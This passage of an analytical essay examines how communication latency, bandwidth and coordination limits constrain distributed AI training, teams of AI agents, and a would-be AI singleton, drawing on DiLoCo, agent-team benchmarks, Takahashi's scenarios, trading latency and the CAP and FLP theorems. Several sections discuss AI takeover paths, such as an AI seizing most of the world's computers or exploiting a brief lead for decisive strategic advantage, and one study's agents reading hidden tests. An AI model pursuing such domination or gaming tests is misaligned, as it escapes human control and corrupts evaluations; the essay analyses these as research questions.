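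Bandwidth is a greater problem for distant sites. In a standard all-reduce, each site must receive nearly two numbers for every weight in the model. For 100 billion weights at two bytes per number, that comes to about 400 GB per step, which takes 32 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also found that latency eventually limits training. A training step passes through all the layers forwards and then backwards. If a model has 100 blocks, each requiring two multiplications in each direction, and each multiplication and its data exchange take at least 9 microseconds, then each step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. A three-month run has time for at most about two billion steps. Larger batches stop helping beyond some point, so engineers can't make up for a shortage of steps just by processing more text in each one.

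From these assumptions, they calculated that no three-month training run could exceed about 10^31 operations, however many chips it used. Limited bandwidth would start to waste computing power at about 10^28 operations, a hundred times the largest run at the time. The latency limit falls with the square of the delay. Even in a very inefficient arrangement where every multiplication had to wait for a signal to travel 1,000 km, the limit would be about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, roughly the size of the largest runs in 2024, if the links had enough bandwidth.

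Their results are uncertain by an order of magnitude or more because they depend on the square of quantities such as the batch size. They also assume that all copies of the model exchange adjustments at every step, which newer methods avoid.

### DiLoCo and training across several sites

In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps without contacting the others. The sites then average the changes in their copies since the common starting point and use the result to update a shared model, from which they all start the next round. In the original experiments, eight groups of chips exchanged updates once every 500 steps. This reduced communication 500-fold compared with exchanging updates at every step, and the final model was about as good. These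 models were small, with at most a few hundred million weights.

Google researchers published two follow-ups to DiLoCo in 2025. Streaming DiLoCo sends the weights in portions while training continues, so the chips don't have to stop for one large transfer. In models with up to a few billion weights, it cut the bandwidth needed by about a factor of 100 at similar quality. The second, a study of how DiLoCo scales, found that it compares better with ordinary training as models grow, if engineers tune it well. Using more separate copies can still reduce quality, because the copies drift apart between exchanges.

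Other groups have used these methods over long distances. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens using computers on three continents. The sites exchanged updates every 100 steps and compressed each number from 32 bits to 8, so they sent 400 times less data than usual. The chips spent 83 to 96 percent of their time computing, and the share was lowest when the sites were spread around the world.

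In 2026, Covenant AI used a related method to train a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. At six operations per weight per token, that is about 5 × 10^23 operations, far more than INTELLECT-1 used but only about one two-hundredth of 10^26. Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo, also from 2026, lets sites continue without waiting for the slowest one. Google DeepMind used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of two to five gigabits per second. None of these runs shows that the method works as well at the scale of the largest commercial models.

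Large companies have also trained across several data centres by building faster links. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, synchronising all its copies at every step. In 2025, Microsoft connected AI data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia, roughly 1,000 km apart, with a dedicated fibre network to let them work on the same training run.

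DiLoCo works because copies of a model that train on different text can go minutes or hours without each other's updates. The chips that share one copy still have to exchange results at every layer, so DiLoCo doesn't remove the waits inside each site. Nobody has found a similar way for distant chips to work separately on a single token, so a model trained across a continent still usually generates each answer inside one building.

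## One fast mind against many slower ones

A company can't make one AI model answer faster by adding chips a thousand kilometres away, but it can run more copies of the model there. The copies hardly need to communicate if each has its own task, but when they share a task, their value depends on how well having more copies can make up for less speed or ability.

A mind that runs a thousand times faster than a person can do the work of a thousand ordinary minds by taking their jobs in turn, provided it can store all the unfinished ones, but a thousand ordinary minds can't match it on a task whose steps must be done in order. Apart from memory, a given amount of computing is at least as useful in one fast mind as in many slow ones. But signal delay and heat limit how fast one mind can run, while the number of slow minds can keep growing, so it matters how many of them a fast one is worth.

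### Kasparov against the World

In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a World team of more than 50,000 people, who chose each move by plurality vote. Four young players recommended moves, and team members posted and criticised analysis on a public forum. For most of the game, the voters followed Irina Krush, a 15-year-old American who combined the forum's ideas with her own. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but he said he had never put as much effort into any other game. Later analysis suggested that the World could still have drawn the queen and pawn ending.

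Most of the voters would have lost quickly to Kasparov on their own, so the team made up for a large difference in ability. The voting probably contributed little, since most people were choosing between moves that a much smaller group had already examined. The slow pace helped more, because the team had about two days for each pair of moves, which was enough time to test an idea and spread the result. In a tournament game, with a few minutes per move, 50,000 people could have voted but hardly deliberated. The game isn't a clean experiment, because both sides could use chess computers and Kasparov read the team's forum.

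Chess computers allow a better comparison, since their processors can be identical. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had 480 chess chips and examined up to about 200 million positions per second. Chips that search the same position waste effort on lines that another chip's result would have ruled out. Deep Blue's designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, reported in 2002 that 24 chips searched about 18 times as fast as one in quiet positions, but only 7 times as fast in positions with long forcing sequences, where each move dictates the reply. For all 480 chips, they estimated an efficiency of about 12 percent in quiet positions and 8 percent in forcing ones, equivalent to about 58 and 38 fully efficient chips.

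Giving one processor more time avoids this waste, but it also has diminishing returns. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson played versions of his chess machine Belle that looked different numbers of moves ahead against each other. Each extra half-move takes roughly five times as much searching. At shallow depths, an extra half-move added about 200 rating points, enough to score 76 percent against the weaker version, but it added less at greater depths.

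### How many workers a faster one is worth

Economists who study research use a simple formula for this trade-off. If N researchers each work at speed s, their output is proportional to

s × N^λ,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the output. At lower values, some of the extra effort goes into duplicated work, waiting and coordination, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. A group of ordinary workers matches one worker who is s times faster when N^λ = s, so it needs s^(1/λ) members. At λ = 0.5, matching a hundredfold speed-up takes 10,000 workers.

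| λ | Workers needed to match one who is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 10^6 |
| 0.75 | 22 | 460 | 10^8 |
| 0.6 | 46 | 2,200 | 10^10 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10,000 | 10^12 |
| 0.25 | 10,000 | 10^8 | 10^24 |

Deep Blue's figures show that λ depends on both the task and the size of the group. With 24 chips, λ was about 0.9 in quiet positions and 0.6 in forcing ones. With all 480 chips, it was between 0.59 and 0.66.

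An Earth-sized sphere with the brain's energy efficiency and no coolant could power about 10^16 minds at roughly human speed. By the formula, they would match one mind running a million times faster if λ were 0.375, and beat it if λ were higher. This rough threshold assumes that λ stays the same as minds are added, which Amdahl's law makes unlikely for any single task.

λ is hard to estimate from the history of research because fields tend to grow while their remaining problems get harder. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, which found that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Bloom's group measured productivity as progress per researcher, which amounts to setting λ at 1 and attributing the whole 18-fold rise to ideas becoming harder to find. If λ were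 0.5, the larger workforce would be only 4.2 times as effective as the old one, and ideas would be 4.2 times harder to find. The data fit both values, so economists often assume one, commonly between 0.5 and 1, and check how much their results depend on it.

Forecasts of AI-driven research are sensitive to this choice. In response to the worry that research gets harder, Genewein and colleagues point out that a developer could run 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by moving computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They count each additional copy at full value. At λ = 0.5, 20 times as many copies would produce only about 4.5 times as much research.

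The losses are much larger in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. A company runs 200,000 copies of a coding AI, which together equal 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast as before, because coding is just one part of research and the experiments still take time and computing power. So extra speed is worth less than the formula implies whenever some of the work doesn't speed up.

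### Long reasoning against many attempts

Language models allow a direct test, because the same model can use its computing for one long chain of reasoning or for many separate attempts. Researchers usually compare the two at equal total computation, which suits the question because a model running ten times faster does as much computation in an hour as ten copies at normal speed.

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, tested five open models on three difficult reasoning benchmarks. In one condition, a model produced several independent chains of reasoning and took the most common answer. In the other, each chain built on the previous attempt. The sequential approach was more accurate in 95.6 percent of configurations, with gains of up to 46.7 percent. It improved further when the final vote gave more weight to chains in which the model was more certain.

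Later results are less favourable to long reasoning. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, tested five inexpensive models on 350 tasks in mathematics, programming and computer use. Two of the models were also tested on revision, in which they criticised their own first answer and then corrected it. On 60 mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 77 percent with a single answer, 80 percent with revision and 87 percent by generating three answers and picking one. Revision used far less than its allowed budget and cost about half as much as choosing among three answers, so the two methods weren't compared at equal cost. But revision made the other model, Qwen3-Next, slightly worse at mathematics, and it reduced Flash's success on workflow tasks, such as operating apps, from 49 to 34 percent.

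Revision can make a model worse because it may spoil a correct answer. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of right answers it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − p)r − pd,

which is positive only if p is below r/(r + d). For example, a reviser that repairs 30 percent of wrong answers and spoils 10 percent of right ones helps only if the first answers are less than 75 percent accurate. More thinking time is therefore most useful to a mind that can recognise when it was already right.

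*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models can sustain long chains of reasoning and gain from them on hard problems, while others can't and should keep their reasoning short whatever the difficulty. Extra reasoning also can't supply missing facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that it can even lower performance on questions that depend on knowledge. Both findings weaken the case for speeding up a present model, which might accumulate mistakes over its additional centuries of reasoning.

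Separate attempts avoid this because an error in one doesn't affect the rest, and *AgentTTS* (2025) uses repeated sampling partly for that reason. But they work less well on problems the model rarely solves. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Reaching a 99 percent chance takes seven attempts when p is 50 percent and about 4,600 when p is 0.1 percent. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once a model has solved the easy problems, each additional problem often needs exponentially more computation. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots, so their attempts are less independent than the formula assumes.

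### The value of a reliable checker

A correct answer among thousands of attempts is useful only if someone can identify it. Yang and colleagues compared ways of selecting from the same sets of three candidate programs, for five models and 100 problems each. The models solved 419 of the 500 cases when they answered once. When each model judged its own three candidates, the total fell to 376. When a simple rule chose the program that passed the most public test examples, the total rose to 453, and the cost was 12 to 49 percent lower.

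Most of the judge's disadvantage arose because it sometimes failed to return a usable choice. A simple fix, submitting the first available candidate in those cases, would have recovered 61 solutions and left the judge 16 behind the tests. In mathematics, where no tests were available, the corrected judge did about as well as a majority vote, with 186 correct answers out of 292 against 182.

Many slow minds should therefore best make up for their lack of speed in work where answers have a quick and reliable test, such as finding a program that runs correctly or a proof that a computer can verify. A large slow machine could spread such a search over its whole volume and collect only the successes. Testing a scientific theory or a military strategy, however, may take longer than producing it.

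Several attempts by a weaker model also usually failed to match one attempt by a stronger model. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95 percent of the mathematics problems in one try, at an average cost of 10 cents. Flash's best result, 87 percent, cost almost 18 cents at the provider's peak price. On the workflow tasks, Opus succeeded 93 percent of the time, and no method raised a cheaper model above 51 percent. Programming was the exception, but Flash beat Opus there even with a single answer.

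### Which tasks benefit from a team of AI agents

Separate attempts are the simplest way to use many copies. Copies can also divide a task and exchange messages as they work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied this with agents, language models that work in steps and use tools such as web search. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

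- independent teams, whose agents work alone before a final step joins their outputs without checking them
- centralised teams, in which a coordinator assigns and reviews the work
- decentralised teams, in which all the agents debate with each other
- hybrid teams, with a coordinator and some direct messages between the other agents.

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, task and team. Single agents and teams had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. The table compares the best and worst teams with a single agent on each of the six benchmarks.

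| Task | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | Centralised, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| Searching the web | 32% | Decentralised, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | Decentralised, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
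| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read the news while others study company filings or operations. In the planning tasks, an agent has to build objects in the game Minecraft. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary. Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

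Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. This threshold held in 15 of 16 further combinations of models and tasks. The statistical support is weaker than it looks, because the interaction between team size and single-agent success wasn't reliably significant after the researchers allowed for having only six benchmarks. Their predictive model correctly predicted the best type of team in 87 percent of new cases from the benchmarks used to fit it, but it predicted absolute success rates poorly on other benchmarks.

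### What teams lose in their messages

A theoretical argument suggests why one agent is hard to beat on a fixed budget. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, applied a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team derives from C. Since the messages contain nothing about the answer that isn't already in C,

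I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An ideal agent that can see everything therefore does at least as well as one that receives summaries.

Researchers compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that require several linked facts. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the single agent averaged 42 percent and the teams 33 to 39. With 10,000 tokens the gap almost disappeared: the single agent scored 42.6 percent and the best team 42.3. One kind of team moved ahead when the researchers replaced 70 percent of the words in the material with random ones, apparently because working in separate stages helped it filter out the noise.

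The inequality is certain, but it applies only if one agent can hold all of C and use it well. A planet-sized machine might hold far more information than any of its parts could read, so its regions would have to summarise information for each other. A compact mind with a smaller memory would have no advantage in this respect.

As a team grows, communication also takes up a larger share of its effort. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a single agent took about 7 turns per task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. Their fitted curve implies that doubling a fairly large team more than triples the total turns. They concluded that, with a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have too little left for their own reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the best team size for building web applications at about eight agents, but by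 a different measure, tokens used per agent.

The number of messages needn't grow this fast at larger sizes. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) covers 1,902 runs by teams of up to 16 coding agents. The number of messages at first grew almost with the square of the team's size, mainly because the agents introduced themselves to each other, but growth levelled off in the largest teams as agents began to broadcast. Requiring eight agents to share information through files cut their output by about 42 percent on a task that needed much discussion. On a task arranged as a chain of steps, 16 agents sent hardly any messages to named colleagues.

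When eight agents shared a task with four parts, the four without a part sent 62 percent of the messages. Naming one agent as coordinator did not make it a central hub or reliably improve results. In another task, eight agents each handled one step of a calculation, and all ten runs failed because no agent had the authority to decide whether to round at each step or only at the end. The teams discussed the question every time without settling it. The success rates in this study should be treated with some caution because agents in the main runs could find and read the hidden tests. The results on coordinators and shared files held up in 244 further runs without this access.

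### How errors spread through a team

Dividing a task among more workers creates more places for it to fail. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives this from a simple model in which the final result is wrong if any part contains an undetected error. If each of ten workers errs 5 percent of the time, the result is wrong in 40 percent of cases. If a central reviewer catches four errors in five, this falls to about 10 percent.

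Kim and colleagues' measurements point in the same direction. They give an error amplification factor of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised ones and 4.4 for centralised ones. These factors are estimates, based on records of each run, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The failure rate on whole tasks, however, rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, independent teams failed 63 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for single agents.

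Discussion between agents can correct errors or spread them. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) tested small models on questions designed to mislead them. With three agents, a third round of debate raised the share of wrong answers corrected from 18 to 44 percent. It also raised the share of right answers overturned from 1.5 to 21.5 percent. The third round therefore improves accuracy only if fewer than about 56 percent of the agents' first answers are right.

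The best pattern of connections changed with the size of the group. With three agents, full connection, in which every agent heard from every other, gave 73 percent accuracy, compared with 69 for a star with a central agent and 67 for a ring. With five agents, full connection gave only 52 percent, compared with 57 for the star and 58 for the ring. A machine with short routes between all its parts could therefore spread mistakes as efficiently as discoveries, which is a drawback of the small-world networks that otherwise suit it.

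Adding minds helps much more when their errors are independent and easy to average. In *Controlling Collectives of AI Agents in Reasoning Space with Spatial Transformers* (2026), a swarm of robots had to agree on a direction. The swarm's error fell from 2.79 degrees with 8 robots to 0.34 degrees with 1,024. So 128 times as many robots cut the error eightfold, somewhat less than the elevenfold cut expected from averaging fully independent errors. These robots shared compact numerical information with their neighbours. A group of 64 that communicated only in language broke into 15 separate flocks and slowed to half the intended speed.

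### DeepMind's account of group superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues nevertheless regard groups of human-level AIs as a plausible route to superintelligence. They draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit's idea of a group agent, such as a company, which can have beliefs and goals that differ from those of its members. A fully automated corporation could divide problems among specialists and solve some that no member could solve alone.

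They describe two ways to organise such a group. In a market, agents would trade services, and prices would direct effort to where it was most valuable, without any member needing to understand the whole. In a more centralised group, copies of one AI could exchange far more information than people can, so an artificial chief executive might in effect talk to every employee. Human organisations need many layers of management partly because no human chief executive can do this.

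Like any hub, the executive would still have to handle every message. If a million agents each reported 1,000 tokens, it would have to read a billion tokens per round. If copies of the executive shared the reading, they would form another layer of management.

Groups could also improve themselves. Specialisation saves resources, which the group can use to support more members and narrower specialities. Genewein and colleagues compare this with human society, in which Einstein could work on relativity because other people grew his food. They admit that specialisation among today's AI agents is often superficial, since the specialists are usually the same general model with different instructions. They also admit that most of the gains come from working in parallel.

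Genewein and colleagues leave open whether a group of near-identical models can achieve more than its members do separately, given that human groups benefit from diversity. Early evidence from Kim and colleagues is discouraging. Centralised teams of mixed models did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams of only the stronger model, and mixed decentralised teams gained just 2 points. It is also an open question how to steer large groups and protect them from members that spread false or manipulative messages. Genewein and colleagues also warn that any self-improvement process could stall without a way to evaluate work beyond human ability, which is the problem of the reliable checker on a larger scale.

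Their strongest case combines large numbers with speed. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence, even if no single system were smarter than a person. Such a group could outperform human institutions, but that would not show whether it could beat one much faster mind with the same hardware.

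### Stronger models and larger teams

The largest coding team in the agent experiments had 16 agents, and Kim and colleagues' comparison used at most nine, far fewer than a million. The oldest models tested are also well behind the best of 2026. Some of the measured losses reflect behavior that training could change, such as writing long introductions or splitting up work unnecessarily. Others come from communicating in ordinary language. Kim and colleagues suggest that models might instead share their internal states directly, which could make coordination much more efficient.

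Better models may not need teams for the tasks that now benefit from them. Tran and Kiela ran the same comparison on successive versions of Google's Gemini without a limit on reasoning. Single agents and teams both improved, and the single agent usually kept a slight lead. But developers will also give stronger models harder tasks. One agent may again succeed on these less than half the time, and a team may again help. The 45 percent threshold is therefore a poor guide to how a superintelligence should organise itself.

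The results that depend on the structure of the task should carry over better. A more capable group still can't carry out dependent steps at the same time, and a summary can't contain more information about an answer than the material it summarizes. But a stronger mind might find a shortcut that removes most of those steps, or a test that turns a matter of judgement into a search that many copies can share.

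None of these experiments compared one copy of a model running a hundred times faster with 10,000 copies running at normal speed on the same research problem. That comparison would measure λ directly for AI workers, and developers could run a small version by giving one copy faster hardware than the rest.

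## Acting in time, and as one agent, across a distance

AI agents that share a research problem can usually wait for each other's messages. An agent that has to stop a rival may not have time to wait, and Bostrom's singleton must be able to stop every rival in its domain. Communication delay can therefore limit a singleton even if it never needs to think as one mind.

### Takahashi's argument from prediction

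Koichi Takahashi, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, argued for such a limit in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, which he first presented in Japanese in 2018. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough for complete world domination. Takahashi defines the term more specifically, as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by an opponent.

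He argues that if two agents control similar amounts of matter and energy, the one that better predicts the other's actions has the advantage. A prediction helps only if it reaches further ahead than the rival's response time and the latency between the two agents. For example, if signals take 40 milliseconds each way, an agent's latest information about its rival is 40 milliseconds old, and its own action takes another 40 to arrive, so it has to predict what the rival will be doing 80 milliseconds after the moment that information describes.

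The next step in the argument is that extra computing power often buys little foresight, as in searches through possible moves in a game. If each further step multiplies the number of possible courses of events by b, an agent that can perform C operations sees about

h = ln C / ln b

steps ahead. For a chess machine like Belle, a thousand times more computing power buys only about four extra half-moves. The lead stays at four half-moves however powerful both players become, as long as the ratio between them doesn't change.

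On the same assumption, predicting a rival takes much more computation from farther away. For example, if a rival chooses between five moves every millisecond, an agent 300 km away has to look two moves ahead to cover the round trip, which means considering 25 possibilities. From 3,000 km, it has to look 20 moves ahead and consider 95 trillion. Doubling the distance squares the number of possibilities, so a nearby agent could predict the rival better than a distant one with vastly more hardware.

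Takahashi concludes that compact agents have the advantage, because computers that are too far away cannot contribute to a response before it is due.

The step about foresight is the weakest. Takahashi bases it on the fact that many problems take a polynomial or exponential amount of computation, but returns are logarithmic only when the computation needed grows exponentially with a problem's size. If it grows with the cube of the size, a thousand times more computing power can handle a problem ten times larger. A rival with only one sensible move is also easy to predict, however many moves it could make. And an agent that holds all the fuel may not need to predict its rivals.

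### Singleton, multipolar and ecosystem outcomes

Takahashi uses these constraints to sort possible futures. In his singleton scenario, an AI keeps improving itself until it gains a decisive strategic advantage. In the multipolar scenario, something external, such as a treaty, stops every AI short of that point, but a singleton remains technically possible and could still emerge if the balance of power shifted. In the ecosystem scenario, the abilities of AIs level off before any of them can dominate. Many agents then depend on each other, and people depend on them too heavily to switch them off, as with today's power grids. (He also describes a future in which machines never learn to act without human instructions, so the question of dominance doesn't arise.)

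He distinguishes two routes to a singleton. An AI could expand outwards by taking control of most of the world's computers, or inwards by repeatedly redesigning its own hardware. An AI expanding outwards would have to overcome both distance and its rivals' countermeasures, so he thinks this route would require many stringent conditions. The inward route mostly avoids the problem of distance. His argument doesn't rule out a singleton, but it suggests that one would more probably begin as a compact machine. A computer network that "wakes up", one of Vinge's routes to superintelligence, would respond too slowly to predict or control much of the world.

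A singleton could also arise by luck, if an agent that happened to gain a temporary lead made it permanent before the others caught up. Takahashi borrows the term "frozen accident" for this. But he assumes that new technology spreads at a constant rate and that imbalances of power even out with time, which favours coexistence even without the effects of distance. With very fast minds, even a short lead might be enough. A mind running a million times faster than a human would have 83,000 subjective years to use a one-month lead.

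### Trading between Chicago and New Jersey

Rivals in financial markets already compete over milliseconds. Changes in the value of American shares tend to appear first in the price of index futures, which trade in Chicago. The computers that match orders for the New York stock exchanges are in New Jersey, about 730 miles away according to *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014), and light takes just under 4 milliseconds to travel that far.

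Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013), in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, measured how closely traders approached that limit. They compared GPS-timed records from 558 trading days between 2010 and 2012. Whenever the futures price moved, they checked how orders in New Jersey changed in each of the 30 milliseconds before and after. On one day in February 2012, for example, traders shifted orders for an average of about 800 shares of one fund in the seventh millisecond after a move.

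In April 2010, the fastest responses took 7.25 to 7.95 milliseconds. Later that year, Spread Networks opened a more direct fibre-optic line, which reportedly cost about $300 million, and the time fell to 6.65 milliseconds. Other companies then built microwave networks, because signals travel faster through air than through glass. Laughlin and colleagues estimated these networks' latencies at 4.2 to 5.2 milliseconds, compared with a minimum of 3.93 at the speed of light. They estimated that saving about three milliseconds cost more than $500 million, including five years of operation.

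The buyers were paying for low latency and hardly needed the bandwidth. About a fifth of all trading in SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500 index, was a direct response to the futures price. The researchers estimated that this trading used only about one bit of information per second, much like Edison's stock ticker.

Some trades in New Jersey even matched price changes in Chicago less than 3.93 milliseconds after they happened. Laughlin and colleagues suggested that algorithms might be predicting the changes, or that firms were sending orders to both markets at times agreed in advance. Either method lets distant machines act together without waiting for a signal, but only if the event is predictable or the machines already have a plan.

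These results support Takahashi's claim that competition draws agents towards the places where they act. A much larger computer in a third city could analyse the same news more thoroughly, but its orders would arrive after the price had changed. Being fastest did not give any firm control of the market. Fewer than 2 percent of registered trading firms practised high-frequency trading, and they accounted for an estimated 50 to 80 percent of the volume on American stock exchanges. But one analyst estimated that the industry's revenue fell from $7.2 billion in 2009 to $1.8 billion in 2012 because of lower volumes and more competition. The market looks more like an ecosystem of similar rivals than a singleton. This is limited evidence about superintelligence, since trading firms have to obey regulators and can't seize each other's computers.

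### The best place between two markets

The best location for a computer is less obvious when its decisions depend on two places. In *Relativistic statistical arbitrage*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2010) considered a trader dealing in two securities whose prices tend to converge again after they diverge, such as one company's shares listed in two countries. When a gap opens, the trader buys the cheaper security and sells the more expensive one. A computer at one exchange would see the price there immediately, but it could see the other exchange's price and trade there only after a delay.

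They showed that the best location is usually somewhere in between. In their simplest case, it lies at a fraction

a_B/(a_A + a_B)

of the way from exchange A to exchange B, where a_A and a_B are the speeds at which the two prices return to normal. If the speeds are equal, the best place is the midpoint. If the price at A returns three times as fast, the computer should be only a quarter of the way from A to B. Wissner-Gross and Freer calculated these points for every pair of 52 major exchanges, using share turnover as a stand-in for the speeds. Many of them are in the ocean. Science News' *Trading places* mentions an empty lot in Uzbekistan and a barge off southern Chile.

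Fifty-two exchanges make 1,326 pairs. Each pair has its own best location, and one compact mind can't be at all of those locations at once. Being close therefore favours small agents over large ones, but it also favours having many of them.

Wissner-Gross and Freer also modelled a chain of trading centres, each trading on price differences with its neighbours. Slow price changes travelled along the chain at much less than the speed of light, while fast fluctuations died out before they reached the next centre. The model leaves out random noise and concerns only prices. If a federation of AI agents behaved similarly, its members would deal with brief disturbances locally and the centre would learn only of lasting trends.

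### Where the world is slow enough for delay not to matter

Many contests move far more slowly than trading. According to Wissner-Gross and Freer, the price gap between two listings of the same share typically takes one to five days to halve. A gap that halves in one day closes by less than a millionth in the 67 milliseconds that light takes to reach the far side of the Earth. The table compares this halving time and other rough durations with a signal's round trip of 134 milliseconds.

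| Event | Rough duration | Round trips to the far side of the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic trade | 0.5 milliseconds | 0.004 |
| Human reaction | 250 milliseconds | 2 |
| Flight of an intercontinental missile | 30 minutes | 13,000 |
| Price gap between two share listings halves | 1 day | 640,000 |
| Cargo ship crosses the Pacific | 2 weeks | 9 million |
| Construction of a power station | 3 years | 700 million |

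A central agency on Earth could supervise everything in the last four rows without much trouble from the speed of light. Physical threats also travel more slowly than the news of them. If a threat sets out from a distance D at speed v, and its departure is visible, the warning arrives

D/v − D/c

before the threat does. A hostile ship from a star ten light-years away, travelling at a tenth of light speed, would give 90 years' warning. At 99 percent of light speed it would give 37 days. An attack on a computer network travels as a signal and may give no warning at all, so the defence against it has to be local.

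Takahashi adds that fast rivals might still have to wait for experiments, because better hardware may depend on untested physical effects. Simulation often doesn't help, because calculating the behaviour of matter from its smallest parts generally takes longer than watching it happen. A fast mind could spend a subjective century planning a factory, but workers or robots would still need months to build it, and a distant government could notice the construction.

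### One record at two sites

An agent could also respond quickly to distant events by stationing copies of itself near them in advance. Takahashi argues that two theorems about distributed computer systems limit this strategy.

The first is the CAP theorem, which the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed in 2000. Suppose a singleton has one copy in New York and another in Tokyo, and they share a record of whether a truce with a rival is in force. The New York copy changes the record from "yes" to "no", but the link between the cities fails before the change reaches Tokyo. If the Tokyo copy then has to decide whether the truce still holds, it can either give the outdated answer "yes" or wait until the link works again.

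CAP stands for consistency, availability and partition tolerance. A system is consistent if every site answers as though there were a single record that changes everywhere at once. It is available if every request that reaches a working site gets an answer. It tolerates partitions if it keeps its guarantees even when the network loses messages between sites. Gilbert and Lynch (2002) proved in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* that no system can have all three. Suppose New York changes a record while the network is losing every message to Tokyo. The Tokyo copy has received nothing, so it can't distinguish this from the case where New York left the record alone. It has to give the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong in one of them.

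Their 2002 paper also shows that a delay is enough to cause the same failure if there is no limit on how long a message may take, because the Tokyo copy can't tell a late message from a lost one. Course notes from the University of Washington point out that real networks do fail, so in practice a designer has to choose between consistency and availability.

Another computer scientist, Daniel Abadi, objected that the theorem is irrelevant as long as the network works. Brewer replied that every network has some latency, and that a broken link is simply the case where latency becomes infinite. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) combines the two positions in a numerical relation between latency, waiting time and inconsistency. The simplest version is easy to derive. Let L be the latency between two sites, w the time a site waits before it answers a request, and s the greatest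 age, at the time of the request, of a change that the answer might miss. News from the other site takes L to arrive, so

w + s ≥ L.

Light takes 36.2 milliseconds to travel from New York to Tokyo, according to *Transmission of market orders through communication line with relativistic delay* (2020). If a copy in Tokyo answers a request after 10 milliseconds, it may miss a change that the New York copy made as much as 26.2 milliseconds before the request. For a mind running a million times faster than a human's, those 26.2 milliseconds are equivalent to more than seven hours.

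### Agreeing on one action

The second theorem is about agreement. Suppose the copies in New York and Tokyo have to decide together whether to attack or hold back, and the New York copy hears nothing from Tokyo. The Tokyo copy may have broken down, or its message may still be on the way. If the New York copy waits, it might wait forever, but if it decides alone, the Tokyo copy might do the same and choose the opposite.

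*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that adding participants doesn't remove this problem. Any procedure a group uses to agree on one of two values might never finish if even one member can fail. The proof assumes an asynchronous system, in which messages always arrive eventually but may take any amount of time, and no member can use a clock to tell a slow member from a failed one. In such a system, there is always some order of deliveries that keeps both outcomes possible. According to *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), the paper settled a dispute that had lasted five to ten years.

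The theorems assume different failures and concern different tasks. Fischer and colleagues assume a network that delivers everything and a member that may stop, while the CAP theorem assumes working sites and a network that may lose messages. *Paper summary* (2015) notes that keeping a shared record is slightly easier than reaching agreement, and that a known method does it even when members can fail. The method saves each change at a majority of sites and reads from a majority. Any two majorities share at least one site, so a reader always finds the latest change. If the network splits, sites in the smaller part must wait. With only New York and Tokyo, a majority means both, so losing either stops the system. Adding London would let any two continue without the third.

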